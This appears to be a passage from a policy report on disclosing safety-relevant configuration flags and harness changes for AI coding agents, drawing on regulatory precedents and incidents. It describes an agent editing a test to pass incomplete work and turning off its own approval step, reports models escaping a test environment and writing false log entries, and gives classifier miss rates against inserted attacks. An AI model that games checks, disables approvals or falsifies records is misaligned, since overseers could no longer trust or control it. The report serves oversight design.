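| Context and memory | What the model receives and what the agent keeps between sessions |
| Tools | The actions available to the agent |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures |
| Sandboxing | The files, networks and programs the agent can reach |
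| Permissions | Actions that are automatic, need approval or are forbidden |
| Verification and monitoring | Checks on the agent's work, and logs |
| Runtime | Time limits, retries and saved progress |

The record separates sandboxing from permissions because either can fail while the other works. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete the user's project if it doesn't need approval to do so, and an approval rule cannot contain a program that has escaped its sandbox. A company that reported only a "security layer" would not reveal which of these risks its product had.

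The maker would publish a description of each release and list which parts may change afterwards and which may not. Each run would then produce its own records, starting with the initial configuration, including the model version. Later entries would give every material change, who requested and authorised it, and how long it lasted. The last entry would give the final configuration and the outcome. A change is material if it alters any of the eight components, the model, or the ability to track and reverse changes.

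Gertler and colleagues developed the run records partly because agents can now edit their own harnesses. In their example, an agent changes a test so that it accepts incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval that the tool required. Someone reading the whole sequence would see a loss of control that isn't apparent in any single step.

The same records would help with hidden modes, since a user in an experimental arm would have a different starting configuration from other users. But the example entry for Claude Code lists parts that users or their administrators may change and omits flags that Anthropic can change from its servers. A regulator that adopted the record would have to require those flags too, along with the share of users who have each configuration, which nobody can work out from a single run.

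An agent that can change its own permissions might also change the record, so the proposal stores the record where the agent cannot write to it and has a separate system compare it with the configuration in force. This precaution is necessary. After OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, an independent investigation found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where the recorded commands differed from the ones the agents had run.

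Claude Code does not produce the run records. Without a legal duty to disclose, Gertler and colleagues expect pressure to come first from benchmark leaderboards, which could refuse results without a harness description, and from large customers, who could demand one before buying. The US government took the second route after a 2021 executive order, when it added the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, to federal purchasing rules.

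### NHTSA and the hidden Tesla setting

A regulator can also ask about a single mode. In the United States, car makers certify the safety of their own vehicles, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not receive a list of software settings before a car goes on sale. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car but requires the driver to supervise, and it regularly prompts the driver to apply some force to the steering wheel. In June 2023 a hacker who examines Tesla's software reported a hidden setting, which journalists called "Elon mode", that removed these prompts.

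NHTSA was already investigating Autopilot when, in July, it ordered Tesla to explain the setting, including its purpose, when Tesla had introduced it and how many cars had it. The agency was concerned that drivers would pay less attention without the prompts. Tesla answered the following month, but NHTSA treated the answer as confidential, so the public did not learn how many drivers had the setting. In December Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's ordinary checks on drivers. It is unclear whether the hidden setting influenced the recall.

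NHTSA's order required far less work from Tesla than a permanent reporting duty would have, and it concerned a setting that plainly affected safety. But NHTSA could ask about the setting only because an outsider had found it. An AI regulator should have the same power to demand answers within a few weeks, mainly to follow up on complaints, leaks and audits. It would still need companies to report, without being asked, the modes that exist only on their servers, because outsiders can't inspect those.

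### Which flags should count

All of these designs need a rule for separating safety-relevant flags from the hundreds that affect only colours, menus or usage statistics. No law or published standard contains such a rule for AI agents. The following test is a synthesis of the precedents above and the evidence on how harnesses affect safety. A flag counts if any of its possible values changes one of these things:

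- **Tools:** what the agent can do and which systems it can reach.
- **Permissions:** what it may do without asking, and the limits of its sandbox.
- **Autonomy:** when it starts work, how long it continues alone and how many helpers it can start.
- **Memory:** what it keeps between sessions, and what it drops from a long one.
- **Model:** which version answers, and with how much reasoning effort.
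- **Safeguards:** filters, safety instructions and monitoring, as well as the plans and prompts that users rely on to check the agent.

Under this test, the flag for Agent Swarms in Claude Code counts because it lets an agent lead a team of others. The 40-line cap on plans counts because users check the agent's intentions by reading its plan. A flag that sets what share of usage events the program reports does not count. A build-time flag whose code is missing from the public program also does not count until the maker ships a build that includes it.

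Changes to instructions are harder to classify, because a sentence about tone may also make a model less cautious. The maker should run the same attacks and risky tasks with the old and new wording. It needs about 2,300 independent attacks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. If the new wording raises the rate by more than an agreed margin, the flag counts as safety-relevant, whatever its purpose.

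The comparison should be with the last configuration the company reported, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed. The company should repeat the comparison when it changes the model, because the same instructions can affect models differently. In a study of 180 transcripts, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models the same instructions to help users check their answers. One model reached the top score for such help, while another did not improve.

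The test would still miss some flags that matter. The display change that hid Claude Code's lost-reasoning bug, for example, would probably not have counted. A longer list of categories would catch more such cases, but it would soon include nearly every flag.

### Who should see what

Giving everyone the same information would either expose too much or leave regulators with too little. The proposed division in the table is based on what each group could do with the information.

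| Information | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Customer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-relevant flags and their values | Full list, in confidence | Full list for the product under test, in confidence | Values on their own account | Number of flags in each category |
| Share of users with each configuration | Yes | Yes | No | Only for widely used configurations |
| Safety results for each configuration | Full results | Full results | Summary for their own configuration | Summary |
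| Experiments on safety-relevant flags | Before the start | Before the start | When they enter the experiment, with a way to leave | Within 90 days |
| Emergency changes | Within 72 hours | Before the next test | At once, if they affect what the agent may do | After the repair |

The 72-hour limit matches New York's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, and the 90-day period comes from the DETOUR bill. Both are starting points that regulators could adjust as they learn how much work the reports create.

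Customers need the flag values on their own accounts because they decide how closely to watch the agent. Someone who knows that confirmations are off can keep a backup or use a test folder. Evaluators need the share of users on each configuration to decide which ones to test first. The public needs to know whether published safety results still cover most users, but does not need individual flag names.

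Small companies should have lighter duties. A start-up with a few hundred customers could send the list once a year and, between filings, report only new tools, looser permissions and weaker safeguards. The regulator could still ask it about a particular flag.

### A week's notice for auto mode

Advance notice is practical even for a product that changes almost every day. On 7 August 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on three of its plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It also said that Claude Code would return to manual approval if the classifier reviewing its actions blocked three in a row or twenty in one session.

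The announcement also stated who would be affected. Users who hadn't chosen a default would see a notice in the product and move to auto mode. Those who had chosen another default might be asked once whether to switch, and nothing would change for anyone with a pinned default. Auto mode stayed optional for large companies and API customers so that administrators could review it first. Users could leave the mode with a keyboard shortcut, and administrators could turn it off across their organisation.

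Anthropic published its evidence as well, including some unfavourable results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic advised customers to continue their own reviews of high-stakes changes to important systems.

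In a sample of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. The sample also came only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because auto mode and the testers judged the same dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed.

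On 22 October Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week. The same page says its data are specifically about Claude Code. Anthropic had used the findings to improve auto mode in all its products, but the findings did not show how well it worked in the other apps. A regulator could prevent this gap by requiring every notice to name the products and versions the company tested.

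Such notices should at least state what changed, when it changed, which users it affects, how to refuse it, which version was tested and what weaknesses are known. Anthropic disclosed almost all of this for Claude Code, though no law required it. A company should also report when it reverses such a change, because customers who rely on the classifier should know when it is off.

### The designs and the known incidents

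The next table applies each design to six incidents, assuming the rule covered the company's product and the company followed it honestly. "Yes" means the regulator or the affected users would have learned of the change.

| Incident | List of conditions | Version identifier | Approved range | Notice of experiments | Harness record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4 in Bing in India | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a change outside the range | Yes | Yes |
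| 40-line plans in Claude Code | Yes | Yes, if it covers prompts | Only if outside the range | Yes | Yes |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | The update, but not the fault | The update, but not the fault | Only with a test for sycophancy | The small A/B test only | The update, but not the fault |
| Old instructions in Grok | No, if xAI had forgotten them | Yes, if it covers code around the model | Only with a new test after each change | No | Yes, if it includes the full text sent to the model |
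| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | No | The update, but not the bug | Only with tests of long pauses | No | Only if someone checked actual behaviour |
| Invisible limit in Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Yes, if it covers safeguards | Only if outside the range | No | Doubtful |

The entry for Claude Fable 5 is doubtful because one of Anthropic's methods altered the model's internal activity, but the record describes the software around the model. Anthropic disclosed this limit in its system card anyway.

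Disclosure requirements work best for deliberate changes, such as giving users in India a new model or capping some users' plans, because a company can only report what it knows about. To catch unknown bugs and forgotten instructions, a regulator would have to require tests after each safety-relevant change and have someone compare the records with the agent's real behaviour.

In the Bing case, the value of a disclosure rule also depends heavily on Microsoft reporting its tests honestly, and the company had not followed its own agreement on safety reviews. A legal duty with penalties would probably have made its staff more careful, but they might still have failed to report a small test.

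If a regulator could adopt only one design, it should choose the list of conditions, limited to flags that pass the test above. The list would have revealed three of the six incidents, and it would give evaluators what they need to choose configurations. A version identifier would be the best addition because it would reveal changes that the list did not explain. In the Grok case, for example, a new identifier for the text sent to the model would have shown xAI's own staff that something had changed on the evening of 7 July.

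### Objections to disclosure

Requiring companies to report only safety-relevant flags would answer any objection that they run too many experiments to report. If one in ten of Claude Code's 500 or so runtime flags were safety-relevant, the list would have about 50 entries, most of which would stay the same from week to week. A company that changes its agent's permissions too often to keep a list of the changes already has a safety problem.

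Trade secrets are a more serious concern, since a system prompt or a new memory feature can take months to develop and a competitor could copy it in a day. The EPA's division between public test results and confidential device descriptions addresses most of this concern. Gertler and colleagues add that a company can publish a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. Outsiders can then see that a prompt has changed without reading it, while an authorised auditor can check the stored text against the hash. Companies would still lose some secrecy, because even the number of flags in a category may hint at a future product, and officials sometimes leak information. But a rule that protected every hint would also conceal the modes that users most need to know about.

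A detailed list could also show attackers which users have weaker protection. Regulators should therefore never publish current permission values or the accounts that have them, and they would have to secure their own copy. But secrecy gives less protection than companies may hope, because an attacker can install the agent, read the flags that reach that computer and try attacks on it. Customers who do not know their own settings are then less informed than the attacker.

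Notice requirements might delay urgent repairs. It would have been wrong to make OpenAI wait for approval before changing the system prompt of the sycophantic GPT-4o. Companies should be free to turn off a feature or tighten a safeguard at once and report it within 72 hours. Emergency changes that loosen a safeguard are harder to regulate, for instance when a faulty filter is blocking hospital staff from their records. The emissions rules let a manufacturer weaken the controls to protect an engine from damage, but it has to justify doing so. An AI company could do the same in its report and give a date for restoring the safeguard.

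The last objection is that disclosure would produce a lot of paperwork and give regulators little insight. The Volkswagen case supports this, since the company filed applications every year and the EPA relied on them to issue certificates. Disclosure alone depends on the honesty of the people with the most to hide. It becomes much more useful when the regulator checks a sample. Suppose a company has 50 safety-relevant flags and leaves five off its list. An auditor with access to the program and the flag service who picks 10 of the 50 at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one of the missing five, and checking 20 raises the chance to 93%. A company that knew it might be checked this way twice a year would have a strong reason to list every flag.
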